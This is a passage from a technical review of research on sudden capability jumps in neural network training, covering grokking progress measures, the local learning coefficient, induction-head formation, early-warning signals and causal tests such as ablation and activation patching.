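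The restricted loss doesn't give a long warning on every task, as it does in modular addition. Lin and Wang adapted it to a network that judges whether two numbers have the same parity, and it began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss. In the run they illustrate, the network had fitted its training data by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy around epoch 9,600, so the restricted loss gave no warning for nearly the whole plateau.

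A measure can also detect the same structure earlier or later in training depending on the mathematical form in which a researcher looks for it. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, studied this with modular multiplication. For each hidden unit, Sivasankar averaged the activation over all questions with the same answer, found the strongest wave in that list of averages, and counted how many units shared the same wave. The result depends on the order of the list. Multiplication has no simple wave pattern when the answers are in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on, but it becomes addition of places in the list when the answers follow the powers of a suitable number. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1. The numbers 2 and 6 are in places 2 and 3, so their product is in place 5. That entry is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7.

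Sivasankar trained 20 networks for each of three primes and measured the same activations in both orders. In all 60 networks, the measure crossed a fixed threshold earlier in the order based on powers. For the prime 97, a crossing counted only if the measure stayed above the threshold for 500 steps. The average crossing came about 1,240 steps before grokking in the order based on powers and about 1,330 steps after grokking in the natural order, in which nine of the 20 networks never met the rule. Part of this difference comes from the threshold, because untrained networks already score higher in the order based on powers. When Sivasankar required the same rise from each starting level, the measure still reached it first in that order in at least 16 of 20 networks for every prime. A researcher who knew only the natural order would have concluded that the structure usually appeared after grokking.

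In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that existing progress measures describe networks with small weights without explaining why those networks generalise. They propose a simpler measure, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers, and report that it tracks the test loss almost exactly. If so, it gives no more warning than the test loss. It also falls whenever weight decay shrinks the embeddings, however they are arranged. With Nanda and colleagues' five frequencies at equal strength, the embeddings of consecutive numbers would be about 18% further apart than unrelated embeddings of the same length, so a fall in the distance in that network would mostly reflect shrinking embeddings.

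### The local learning coefficient

For most abilities of large models, nobody knows the mechanism in advance, so researchers have also looked for measures that don't require knowing it. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that such measures can reveal hidden progress on several standard grokking tasks, but that they are harder to interpret than measures built from a known algorithm.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used one called the local learning coefficient. It relies on the fact that many small changes to a network's weights leave the loss almost unchanged, and it measures how much room there is for such changes. Let $w^*$ be a set of weights at which the loss has a local minimum, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum. As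 $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero, the volume behaves like

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, and $c$ and $m$ are constants. The table gives four examples, each with two weights and $m = 1$.

| Loss near the minimum | Coefficient $\lambda$ | Shrinkage of the volume when $\varepsilon$ falls 100-fold |
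|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 1 | 100-fold |
| $100w_1^2 + 100w_2^2$ | 1 | 100-fold |
| $w_1^2$, with $w_2$ unused | 1/2 | 10-fold |
| $w_1^4 + w_2^4$ | 1/2 | 10-fold |

$\lambda$ is more like a count of the weights that matter than a measure of curvature. An ordinary weight adds a half, an unused one adds nothing, and one with a very flat effect adds something in between. This is why the first two rows have the same coefficient even though the second bowl is much steeper. The coefficient should rise when a network starts to use more of its weights and fall when it finds a simpler solution.

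No one can calculate the volume directly for a real network, so Hoogland and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ from random samples of nearby weights:

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\big)$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over weights $w$ drawn with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

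The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss, and $\gamma$ controls how closely it stays to $w^*$. A program starts at $w^*$ and takes many small steps, each combining a push towards lower loss, a pull back to $w^*$ and some random noise. If the loss barely rises in many directions around $w^*$, the noise moves the weights without raising the loss much, and the estimate is low. For a simple bowl-shaped loss with $d$ weights and a weak pull, the average rise in loss is $d/(2n\beta)$, so the estimate is $d/2$, which agrees with the definition.

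The definition applies only at a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues found that the estimates were stable if the pull was strong enough, but they left the reason as an open problem. The method also takes a lot of computation. Estimating the coefficient at all the checkpoints of a language model with only 3 million parameters took about 200 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

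### Matching plateaus to changes in the network

Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages at the plateaus of the coefficient, where its smoothed curve is flat when plotted against the logarithm of the training step. They then looked for changes in behaviour and structure within each stage.

Their language model had two layers of attention heads and trained for 50,000 steps. It learned an induction circuit, which needs both layers. A previous-token head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it. When a token "A" comes up again, an induction head in the second layer attends to the token marked "A", which is the "B" that followed it the first time.

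| Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions came close to the best possible from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | The model learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads developed |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads developed, and predictions late in a text improved |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

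The researchers also trained a smaller transformer on linear regression. Each input contained examples of a hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict the next value. In the first stage, the model learned to ignore the examples and predict values near zero, and in the second it learned to use them. In the third and fourth, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, while the coefficient fell. During these two stages, many weights in a layer that rescales the activations went to zero, so other weights no longer affected the output. This probably explains part of the fall in the coefficient. The researchers found no change that matched the fifth stage.

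These matches are encouraging because the researchers placed the boundaries using only the coefficient, and the first four language-model stages reappeared in all five seeds. Measures of curvature showed only one of the four boundaries in the regression model. But the boundaries depend on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the logarithmic time axis and the tolerance for calling a slope flat, so different choices could give different stages, as with the change-point statistics for single curves.

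The search for matching changes was also flexible. A network changes in many ways over several thousand steps, so anyone who tracks enough quantities will find something that changed in almost any interval. A useful baseline would be to place four boundaries at random many times and count how often the same measurements fit the resulting stages as well as they fit the original ones.

The stages also don't show that anything happened suddenly. A plateau is a pause in one summary number, and the change between two plateaus can be slow. LM4 lasted 8,500 steps, half of all the training steps up to the end of that stage. The heads that would form the induction circuit had already begun to connect during LM2, before the outputs or attention patterns changed measurably.

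The unmatched LM5 stage may reflect gaps in what the researchers measured. Wang, Baker and colleagues (*Embryology of a Language Model*, 2025) studied the same model with another method that doesn't require knowing the mechanism in advance. They randomly varied the weights of one attention head at a time and measured how the change in each token's loss related to the change in the average loss. This gives each token a profile with one number per head, and tokens that depend on the same heads should have similar profiles.

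The profiles of tokens in repeated phrases began to change around step 2,000 and did so rapidly before step 10,000, consistent with the known growth of the induction circuit. The method also showed that space tokens had separated according to how many spaces came before them, which the earlier work had missed. This suggests that the model was counting spaces. The arrangement of these tokens was still changing between step 17,500 and the end of training, within the stage for which Hoogland and colleagues found no match. The overall pattern was similar in four seeds. Wang and colleagues don't know how the counting works, and they caution that their tokeniser, which often treats single spaces as tokens, probably makes it more prominent.

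### Early signals and false alarms

A measure that always changes before a jump has not necessarily detected its cause. Sivasankar points out that memorising the training set also came before grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, and by a wider average margin than any of the signals in the study. Yet memorisation is not evidence that the general solution has begun to form. The time at which Sivasankar's signal appeared was also only weakly correlated with when a particular network would grok, with a rank correlation of 0.18. Sivasankar had described an earlier version of the signal as a cause and predictor of grokking, but has withdrawn both claims.

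Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, reports an early signal of grokking on two tasks: turning commands into sequences of actions and tracking the depth of nested brackets. This signal, the commutator defect, measures how much the final weights depend on the order of updates on two batches. It rose before grokking in all 11 command runs and all 15 bracket runs with a measurable signal. Another signal, a change in how closely the weights' path followed a single direction, came before grokking on the bracket task but after it on the command task.

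Xu also fitted a formula for the command task, in which the defect gives $0.149\,t^{1.18}$ steps of warning before a network groks at step $t$. The formula can't hold for slow runs, because when $t$ is above about 39,000, it gives a warning longer than the run up to that point. Xu's slowest run took about 115,000 steps.

Measuring how often a signal appears without a later jump requires runs that don't grok. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how evenly a network's activations spread over the available directions. In all ten transformer runs, this spread fell below a threshold an average of 1,020 steps before grokking. It also collapsed in simpler networks that never grokked. The researchers conclude that the collapse is necessary for grokking in their setting but not sufficient. Ten runs leave the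 claim of necessity uncertain, because the true share of grokking runs in which the collapse comes first could be as low as 69%.

### Forecasting when induction will appear

Gunner Howe, an independent researcher, ran one of the more thorough tests of an early signal. For *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with the same settings and different seeds on an artificial language with repeated passages. Howe counted induction as learned once a model's advantage on repeated text, measured in loss, reached 2 at two consecutive evaluations, which happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

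The signal was the formation of a previous-token head, which the induction circuit needs. It came before induction in every run, by a median of 975 steps. The runs formed the head in almost the same order as they learned induction (rank correlation 0.977).

A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, though Howe chose its threshold with hindsight to make the rule as strong as possible. But the loss crossed that threshold a median of only 50 steps before induction appeared. Rank correlation doesn't measure how early a warning comes, so a rule that triggers at the moment of the jump would rank the runs perfectly while giving no warning. Howe therefore argues that researchers should always report the warning time alongside the correlation.

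Howe turned the signal into a forecast by measuring how much the delay varied in 15 of the runs. The resulting window, from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, contained the true time in all 15 other runs. It is 300 steps wide, compared with 1,750 for the full range of times. Howe then applied the rule to new runs without changing it. It was right in ten of ten runs of a wider model with less repetition in its text, and in nine of ten with a different artificial language.

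Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn induction, and none produced a false positive. Ten were trained on the same language without repeated passages, so induction offered no benefit, and the other five had only one layer, which is too few for the circuit.

This test was easier than it looks. Howe had expected the models trained without repetition to form previous-token heads anyway, but they didn't, because each token in that language depended only on the one before it. A model could predict the next token from the current one without attending to earlier tokens. The controls showed that the signal stays absent when a model has no use for the head, but did not test what happens when a model needs the head for something else.

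Howe therefore altered the language so that the next token also depended on the token before the current one, which made a previous-token head useful on its own. The signal then gave a false alarm in all ten runs that could not learn induction, between steps 650 and 4,400. The head is part of the induction circuit, but its presence doesn't mean the rest of the circuit will form.

The false alarms disappeared when the signal also required a small improvement in copying at the same evaluation. Among ten runs that did learn induction, those where the combined signal appeared earlier always learned it earlier, and the median warning was 1,900 steps. Howe calls the false-alarm rate "certified", which is too strong. With no false alarms in ten blocked runs, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, and with none in all 33 blocked runs across the study, it could still be almost 9%.

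Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the fixed delay of 975 steps. Across 80 runs, Howe found a steadier pattern, in which the signal came about 84% of the way to induction. A forecast of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step was right in all five new runs at another learning rate. But this window is much wider. For an alarm at step 5,500, it runs from step 6,105 to step 7,480, almost as wide as the full range of times in the original 30 runs. The general rule is useful mainly when nobody knows how long a new setup will take.

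The public Pythia models show the same order of events, but not the exact timing. The previous-token head was clearly present after about 1 billion tokens of training, when induction was almost absent. Both were strong by the next checkpoint, at about 2 billion. Induction became strong in this interval in all five Pythia versions that Howe tested, though the lack of checkpoints within the interval may partly explain this agreement.

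Howe's signal works because researchers already know the components of an induction circuit. In a separate set of 466 grokking runs, Howe also tried a measure that did not require such knowledge. It first seemed to warn of grokking 34,200 steps ahead, but in a new test it gave false alarms on runs that did not grok. Howe found that it had mostly been detecting an experimental change to the training rather than signs that grokking was approaching.

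### When to take the measurement

Even a well-defined measure can lead to the wrong conclusion if a researcher reads it only at the jump. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, audited a common measure of complexity called effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a matrix of weights really uses. If $\sigma_i$ are the matrix's singular values, which give its strength in each direction, the effective rank is

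$$\exp\left(-\sum_i s_i \log s_i\right), \qquad s_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

A matrix with 50 equally strong directions has an effective rank of 50, and one with a single dominant direction has an effective rank close to 1.

Truong trained small networks without attention on modular addition, holding the overall size of the weights at a different level in each group of runs. When test accuracy first reached 90%, the solutions in two neighbouring groups appeared about equally complex, with embeddings of effective rank 46 and 48. Measuring only at that point would have missed a large difference that emerged later. After 200,000 steps, the second group's embedding was much simpler, with a rank of 12, while the first group's rank had fallen only to 42 and its test accuracy had never quite reached 100%.

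In the groups that generalised fully, the rank at the jump was typically three to five times its final value. The rank approached that value a median of 18,000 steps after the jump, about as many steps as the networks had taken to reach the jump. In transformers without layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations, the rank at the jump was only 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value. Adding layer normalisation alone reduced the share of simplification completed by the jump from 87% to 25%, though this comparison used few seeds.

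A single snapshot at the jump could therefore suggest that one network's embedding simplified before accuracy rose and that another's had not simplified much, even though both networks learned the same task. Truong does not identify a published study that made this mistake, and notes that careful studies follow the whole curve.

The choice of measure matters as well as the timing. Truong and colleagues found that the spread of activations in a transformer collapsed about 1,000 steps before grokking, while Truong's audit found that the rank of the embedding weights fell long after it. The two studies used different networks and different definitions of grokking, so they don't establish the order of the two changes within one run. Recording both quantities in the same run would establish that order.

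Waiting until the end of training doesn't fully solve the problem either. In some of Truong's runs with weak weight decay, the rank stayed near 22 for a while after grokking, then fell to about 4 as the weights grew. Someone who stopped on that plateau would have mistaken 22 for the final value. Truong therefore checks that the measure has levelled off before using its last value, but a finite run can't rule out a later fall.

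## Testing whether a mechanism causes the jump

An internal change can come before every jump without causing any of them, as memorisation does in grokking. To find out whether a structure causes a jump, researchers have to intervene by removing it from a network, inserting it into a network that lacks it, or changing how it forms during training. The table orders the evidence from weakest to strongest.

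| Evidence | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The structure appears when the score jumps | The structure forms only after the jump | Coincidence, or a common cause of both |
| Removing it from the finished model lowers the score | The finished model ignores the structure | Whether learning it produced the jump |
| Inserting it into an earlier checkpoint raises the score | The earlier model also lacked other necessary parts | Why the structure took so long to form |
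| Changing its formation during training moves or removes the jump | The two merely happen at the same time | Side effects of the intervention |

Removal and insertion test a network whose weights are fixed. Only an intervention during training directly tests why the network learned when it did.

### Induction heads and the use of context

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a study from Anthropic, argues that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text better. The researchers scored in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. They followed 34 models through one training run each. In models with more than one layer, this score rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, and induction heads formed in the same window. A score of 0.4 means the typical probability of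 the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

The evidence on timing is much better for small models. The models with one to six layers had 200 checkpoints each. The larger models, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, had only 14 or 15 each, and the amount of training about doubled from one checkpoint to the next. At most one of these checkpoints falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, where the change occurs, so two events a billion tokens apart could look simultaneous.

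Even if a mechanism appears exactly when the jump happens, both could have a common cause. If models learn to combine layers at that point, induction heads and several other two-layer mechanisms might all appear at once.

The researchers tested this by changing the architecture. An attention head chooses where to look by comparing a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token. They let each head mix a token's key $k_j$ with the key of the token before it:

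$$k'_j = \sigma k_j + (1-\sigma)k_{j-1}$$

The network learns $\sigma$, which lies between 0 and 1. With mixed keys, a single layer can find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. One-layer models normally show no jump in in-context learning, but they did with mixed keys, and two-layer models jumped earlier than they did without them. A one-layer model has no layers to combine, so the jump can't require learning to combine them. The mixed keys could also help other mechanisms that use pairs of neighbouring tokens, and the researchers tried them only in models with one or two layers.

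They also removed (ablated) heads from trained models. In small models built only from attention heads, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all in-context learning. In small models that also had MLPs, the layers of ordinary units that usually follow the attention heads, removing the induction heads reduced in-context learning, but the researchers consider this only suggestive evidence that induction heads were its main source.

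They did no ablations on the larger models. For those models, their evidence is timing, analogy with the small models, and a few examples of induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that also translate or match abstract patterns. The examples show what such heads can do, but not how much of the model's in-context learning depends on them.

### Where removal misleads

A component can look unimportant when it is removed if other components do the same job. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on a matching task. The model saw two handwritten characters with randomly chosen labels, then one of the characters again, and had to give its label. For a long time the model guessed between the two labels, so its accuracy stayed at 50% before jumping to 99.99%.

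All eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree. When Singh and colleagues kept only the strongest and removed all the others, it reached 98% accuracy. Yet removing only the strongest lowered accuracy by just about one percentage point, and removing any other head had almost no effect. A researcher who only removed heads one at a time might therefore wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

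Removing a component can also make it look more important than it is, because damaging any part of a network may lower the score. Removing other components provides a baseline. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares removing the strongest induction head with removing 24 random heads. The induction head mattered clearly more than the random heads in Pythia at 160 million parameters (by 4.3 standard deviations) and somewhat more at 410 million (by 2.1). The difference was weak in GPT-2 models. In Pythia at 70 million parameters, removing the MLP in the induction head's layer hurt copying more than removing the head did.

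A lower score after removing a structure does not show that the structure contributes anything, because the rest of the network may have adapted to it. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* describes a structure that is useful early in training and later becomes vestigial. If other parts of the network have learned to cancel its output, removing it will disrupt them and lower the score even though the network no longer needs it.

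### Training without a reward for copying

If induction heads cause in-context learning in general, preventing them from forming should prevent it too. For *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), Şahin, Feucht and colleagues trained two 1-billion-parameter models on about 42 billion tokens. For one model, they left a token out of the loss whenever it and the token before it had already appeared as a pair in the text. This excluded 32% of tokens and removed most of the reward for learning to copy.

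After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence with 93.7% accuracy, and the altered model with 13.3%. A third model, for which the researchers excluded the same number of tokens at random, reached 93.5%. The drop in accuracy therefore came from which tokens they excluded, not how many.

The altered model could still learn other things from its context. The researchers gave both models 34 tasks that require producing an answer not found in the prompt, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". Some tasks have so few possible answers that the correct one may appear among the solved examples by chance. When the researchers prevented this, the altered model averaged 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. Both began to improve at about the same point in training.

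The jump in the Anthropic researchers' score did disappear from the altered model. It also disappeared from the ordinary model when Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying couldn't predict. So the jump seems to reflect copying, which induction heads plausibly cause, rather than in-context learning as a whole. The main comparison uses only one seed per condition. The altered model still formed some weak induction heads, so the experiment doesn't show that the other abilities can develop without any.

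Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite intervention by mixing short repeated sequences into the early training text of models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters. This strengthened the induction heads but didn't consistently improve learning from examples in the prompt. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on a set of simple tasks such as choosing or capitalising words.

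They then removed the 2% of heads in each layer that scored highest on induction. This reduced performance more than removing random heads did, and the models trained only on natural text lost the most. The models given extra training on copying showed more induction activity but relied less on their strongest induction heads. Higher activity in a mechanism is therefore not enough to show that the model's performance depends on it more.

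### Suppressing grammatical attention in BERT

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* reports a similar intervention on BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads come to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. In ordinary training, this attention structure appeared abruptly at about the time the loss began to drop steeply, between 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Accuracy on BLiMP, a grammar test, jumped soon afterwards. The task is to choose the acceptable sentence from a pair such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself".

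To control the structure, the researchers added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{related pairs}} \gamma$$

$L_{\text{words}}$ is the ordinary loss on the hidden words, and $\gamma$ measures the strongest attention that any head places between two grammatically related words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises this attention, and a negative one rewards it. Each condition had three training seeds.

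| Grammatical attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Encouraged | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

When the researchers used a penalty to suppress the attention structure throughout training, neither the structure nor the BLiMP score showed a clear jump. The penalty also made the model worse at predicting words, but general damage to the network doesn't easily explain the lower grammar scores. Models in which the researchers encouraged the structure predicted words even less well, yet did as well as the ordinary models on BLiMP.

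The timing of the jumps strengthens the case that the attention structure causes the jump in grammar. Suppressing the structure for a short time and then lifting the penalty made its jump earlier and larger. Progressively longer suppression delayed and weakened the jump until it disappeared. The jump in grammar consistently followed the jump in attention, even when the intervention changed the timing of the attention jump.

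*Sudden Drops in the Loss* concludes that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar, which is a little too strong. Models without the structure still scored above 50% on BLiMP, the score expected from guessing, so they learned some grammar. With only three seeds per condition, the gap between the suppressed and ordinary models is about twice its standard error at both points in training. The penalty used to suppress the structure could also have harmed some other use of attention between related words. Penalising attention between unrelated words that are equally far apart would test that.

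With the mechanism suppressed, the loss still dropped abruptly, at around 6,000 steps, as the models apparently learned to use more distant words. The two strategies seem to compete, since models that had gone through this drop no longer showed the usual jump in grammatical attention after the researchers lifted the penalty. Suppressing a mechanism can therefore replace one jump with a different one.

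Simply correlating grammatical attention with BLiMP scores across finished models would have missed its role. Among 25 finished BERT models with different seeds, those with more grammatical attention did no better on BLiMP. But all the models had presumably acquired this attention structure, and small differences in its final strength may not matter after that.

### Three smooth parts and one jump

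The BERT experiment shows that a structure can affect when a jump occurs, but not why the structure forms suddenly. Singh and colleagues studied this question in their character-matching task. They divided the induction circuit's work into three jobs. The first layer performs the previous-token step, and the second matches the current character to its earlier occurrence and copies its label to the output.

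Each job is of little use without the other two. A loss that depends on a product behaves in the same way. Suppose a network has to learn three numbers whose product is 1:

$$L = \frac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$$

Training changes each number in proportion to the slope of the loss. For $a$, this gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1-abc)\,bc$$

If all three numbers start at 0.1, then $bc$ is only 0.01 and $a$ barely moves. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, $a$ starts to grow about 90 times as fast. The table shows how long the product takes to rise, in arbitrary units of time.

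| Numbers held at 1 | Time until the product reaches 0.1 | Time from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| $c$ | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 0 | 2.2 |

The main rise takes about equally long in each case, but the plateau before it shrinks and then disappears. Smaller starting values make the plateau much longer. If all three numbers start at 0.01, their product takes about 98 units of time to reach 0.1. Singh and colleagues use three lists of numbers instead of three single numbers and prove that the point where all of them are zero is a saddle point. The loss there is flat in every direction but isn't at a minimum, so training can stay near it for a long time.

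They then looked for the same behaviour in the transformer by clamping, which means replacing chosen internal values with correct ones at every step of training, so that the rest of the network learns as if it had already learned that part. They used only one induction head because one was enough to produce the jump.

Supplying the correct attention to the previous token hardly changed the curve. Supplying the entire first-layer job made the jump take just over a third as long as the original. With everything except copying supplied, the loss fell smoothly with no plateau. With only copying supplied, a short plateau and a jump remained, and the jump took about a quarter as long as the original. Supplying both copying and the first-layer job left only matching to learn, and the loss again fell almost smoothly.

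These results support the idea that three smoothly learned parts combine to produce the jump. Singh and colleagues isolated copying and matching directly, but not the first-layer job, so the claim that it is also learned smoothly is an inference.

Dividing the circuit into parts also helped explain why its jump was sometimes delayed. Matching took longer to learn, but copying did not, when the researchers used more kinds of character, and the reverse was true when they used more labels. Both changes delayed the full circuit's jump.

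Clamping can reveal smooth learning that measurements of an ordinary run would miss. In the toy model with nothing held fixed, $a$ grows only from 0.1 to 0.2 in the first five units of time, but later goes from 0.46 to 0.97 in just two. When $b$ and $c$ are already in place, $a$ grows smoothly from the start, so its slow start in the ordinary run is due to $b$ and $c$ and doesn't show that $a$ is hard to learn.

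*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a transformer simple enough to describe with 19 numbers. Three of them form the induction head, and their growth drives the drop in loss. The head formed slightly faster when the researchers left out the other 16, so those three are enough to produce the jump in this model.

### Inserting attention patterns into Pythia

Baherwani and colleagues tested the effect of inserting a mechanism into language models trained on ordinary text. Their 50 Pythia models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, and identify the right person in a sentence about John and Mary.

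They represented each task by a single prompt and counted it as learned if the correct next token was the model's most likely one at the end of training. They then searched for the first checkpoint that gave this answer. On the other tasks, as on the number task, the time of the jump varied by seed, larger models succeeded earlier on average, and the probability of the correct token rose steeply.

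For each jump, the researchers compared the first successful checkpoint with the one before it. They used activation patching, which replaces an internal value in one run of a model with the value from another:

1. They ran the successful checkpoint on the prompt and recorded each head's attention pattern, which is how much attention each token pays to every earlier one.
2. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, replaced one head's pattern with the later one, and measured the change in the probability of the correct token.
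3. They discarded heads that had begun to pay more attention to the first token from every position, a common habit with no obvious link to the task.
4. They kept the 16 remaining heads with the largest effects and replaced all 16 patterns at once.

Replacing the selected heads recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. In the number task, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token that the model should copy. Replacing more heads recovered more of the difference, so the ability didn't depend on a single head.

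The earlier checkpoint could therefore already use the right attention patterns, although it didn't produce them. But an attention pattern can contain much of the solution, because when a copying head attends to the correct number, the network has already found it. Inserting that pattern shows that the earlier checkpoint could copy the number once it had the location, but doesn't show that it could have found the location itself.

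**The choice of heads** makes the recovery look more impressive than it is. The researchers chose the 16 heads for raising the probability of the correct token, then used the same probability to measure success. If the effects of 200 heads were pure noise, the best 16 would still average almost two standard deviations above zero. Chance alone probably can't explain such a large recovery, but a stronger test would select the heads on some prompts and patch them on others. It would also help to patch 16 random heads, or to take patterns from two neighbouring checkpoints with no jump in score between them.

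Discarding heads that shifted their attention to the first token creates another bias. Baherwani and colleagues report that many of the heads with the largest effects shifted in this way, especially in early checkpoints. Such a head might help by no longer interfering with the others. Excluding these heads makes the remaining patterns easier to interpret, but it may also overstate how much of the jump came from learning task-relevant attention.

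Single prompts reveal sharp changes that averaging over prompts would hide, but they are a poor measure of a general ability. A model that merely came to prefer "Mary" to "John" would pass the test if "Mary" was the answer, so the test should also include prompts with the names' roles swapped. The researchers found that different prompts for the same task jumped at different times. In the 410-million-parameter models, two prompts for the copying task shared an average of 6 of their 16 selected heads, versus about 1.5 expected by chance. In one run they shared only two. This suggests that the prompts depend on partly shared mechanisms, and that a model doesn't acquire the whole task at once.

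Pythia's later checkpoints are roughly 2 billion tokens apart, so the experiment can't rule out that attention changed gradually between two of them. In a separate experiment, Baherwani and colleagues tested 160-million-parameter models every ten steps, but they used the results to compare when abilities appeared, not to measure how long each attention pattern took to form.

### Whether attention was the bottleneck

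Baherwani and colleagues conclude that learning attention patterns is the bottleneck for these abilities. The patching experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the patterns were enough to produce the answer in a model that was about to learn it anyway. Other parts of the network may have developed just as slowly and become ready only shortly before the attention patterns did.

The three numbers in the product are equally hard to learn. When the product reaches 0.1, each number is about 0.46, and setting any one of them to 1 more than doubles it. A researcher who tried this only with $c$ could easily mistake $c$ for the sole bottleneck.

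One could distinguish these possibilities in Pythia by inserting the same patterns into much earlier checkpoints. If the patterns worked 20,000 steps before the jump, the rest of the network must have been ready to use them by then, and attention would be the likely cause of the delay. If they worked only at the last checkpoint before the jump, other parts probably developed late too.

Another way is to supply different parts from the start of training and compare the results. Gopalani and Hu (2025) did this in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* with a one-layer transformer that added neighbouring numbers in a list. The share of attention on the correct numbers rose gradually before the loss dropped. Multiplying that attention by ten during training shortened the plateau, and reducing the attention lengthened it.

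They also trained networks in which some components already had their final weights. The rest of the network learned without a significant plateau when the attention and embedding weights were final, but the plateau remained when the MLP or the embeddings were final instead. This comparison, which the Pythia experiment lacks, makes a much stronger case that attention was the slow part in this task.

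Baherwani and colleagues provide similar evidence from two artificial tasks in which they knew the correct attention pattern. In the first task, each output bit depended on whether the number of 1s among certain input bits was odd or even. With three relevant bits out of 16, the total loss fell in a series of jumps. In the jump the researchers examined, the network learned one output bit while two attention heads began to focus on the right inputs. Different seeds learned the bits in different orders.

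When the researchers added a bias towards the correct inputs to every head, the network learned smoothly and almost immediately. With eight relevant bits out of 16, the ordinary network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but the one with the bias finished in under 1,000. The number of possible patterns may explain part of the difficulty. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, and 12,870 ways to choose eight. There is only one way to choose all 16, and networks learned that case easily.

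In the second task, the network had to predict how a row of coloured cells would change. Each cell's next colour depended on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, according to a rule the network had to infer from earlier rows. Longer rows produced longer plateaus, and with 512 cells the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. With a bias towards the correct cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every length. In most settings, changing the number of rules or colours had little effect on the plateau, which suggests that finding the relevant cells was the slow part.

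These are good tests of the bottleneck claim because the researchers intervened throughout training. But in both tasks the correct positions follow a fixed layout, whereas an induction head has to find a different position in every text. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that patterns that vary with the text may be learned differently, and that their Pythia results cover only elementary tasks and models below 1 billion parameters.

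The bottleneck can also change with the training data. In Singh and colleagues' task, more kinds of character slowed matching, which determines where the model attends, while more labels slowed copying, which happens once the model attends to the right place. To show that attention delayed a particular jump in Pythia, researchers could restart training from well before the jump and bias the model towards the attention patterns it had later learned. They would also need control runs with an equally strong bias towards unrelated patterns, and runs that supplied other fully trained parts of the network instead of the attention patterns.

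## How far an identified circuit can be trusted

The result of a causal test of a circuit depends on which components the researcher included. For example, Baherwani and colleagues patched 16 heads at each jump, but the network's structure doesn't determine that number. When circuits from two checkpoints differ, the difference may come from a change in the network or from the search itself.

### Finding and scoring a circuit

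To find a circuit, researchers need a list of candidate components, a measure of how much behaviour those components preserve or destroy, and a cutoff. The candidates are usually attention heads and MLPs, or the connections between them, called edges.

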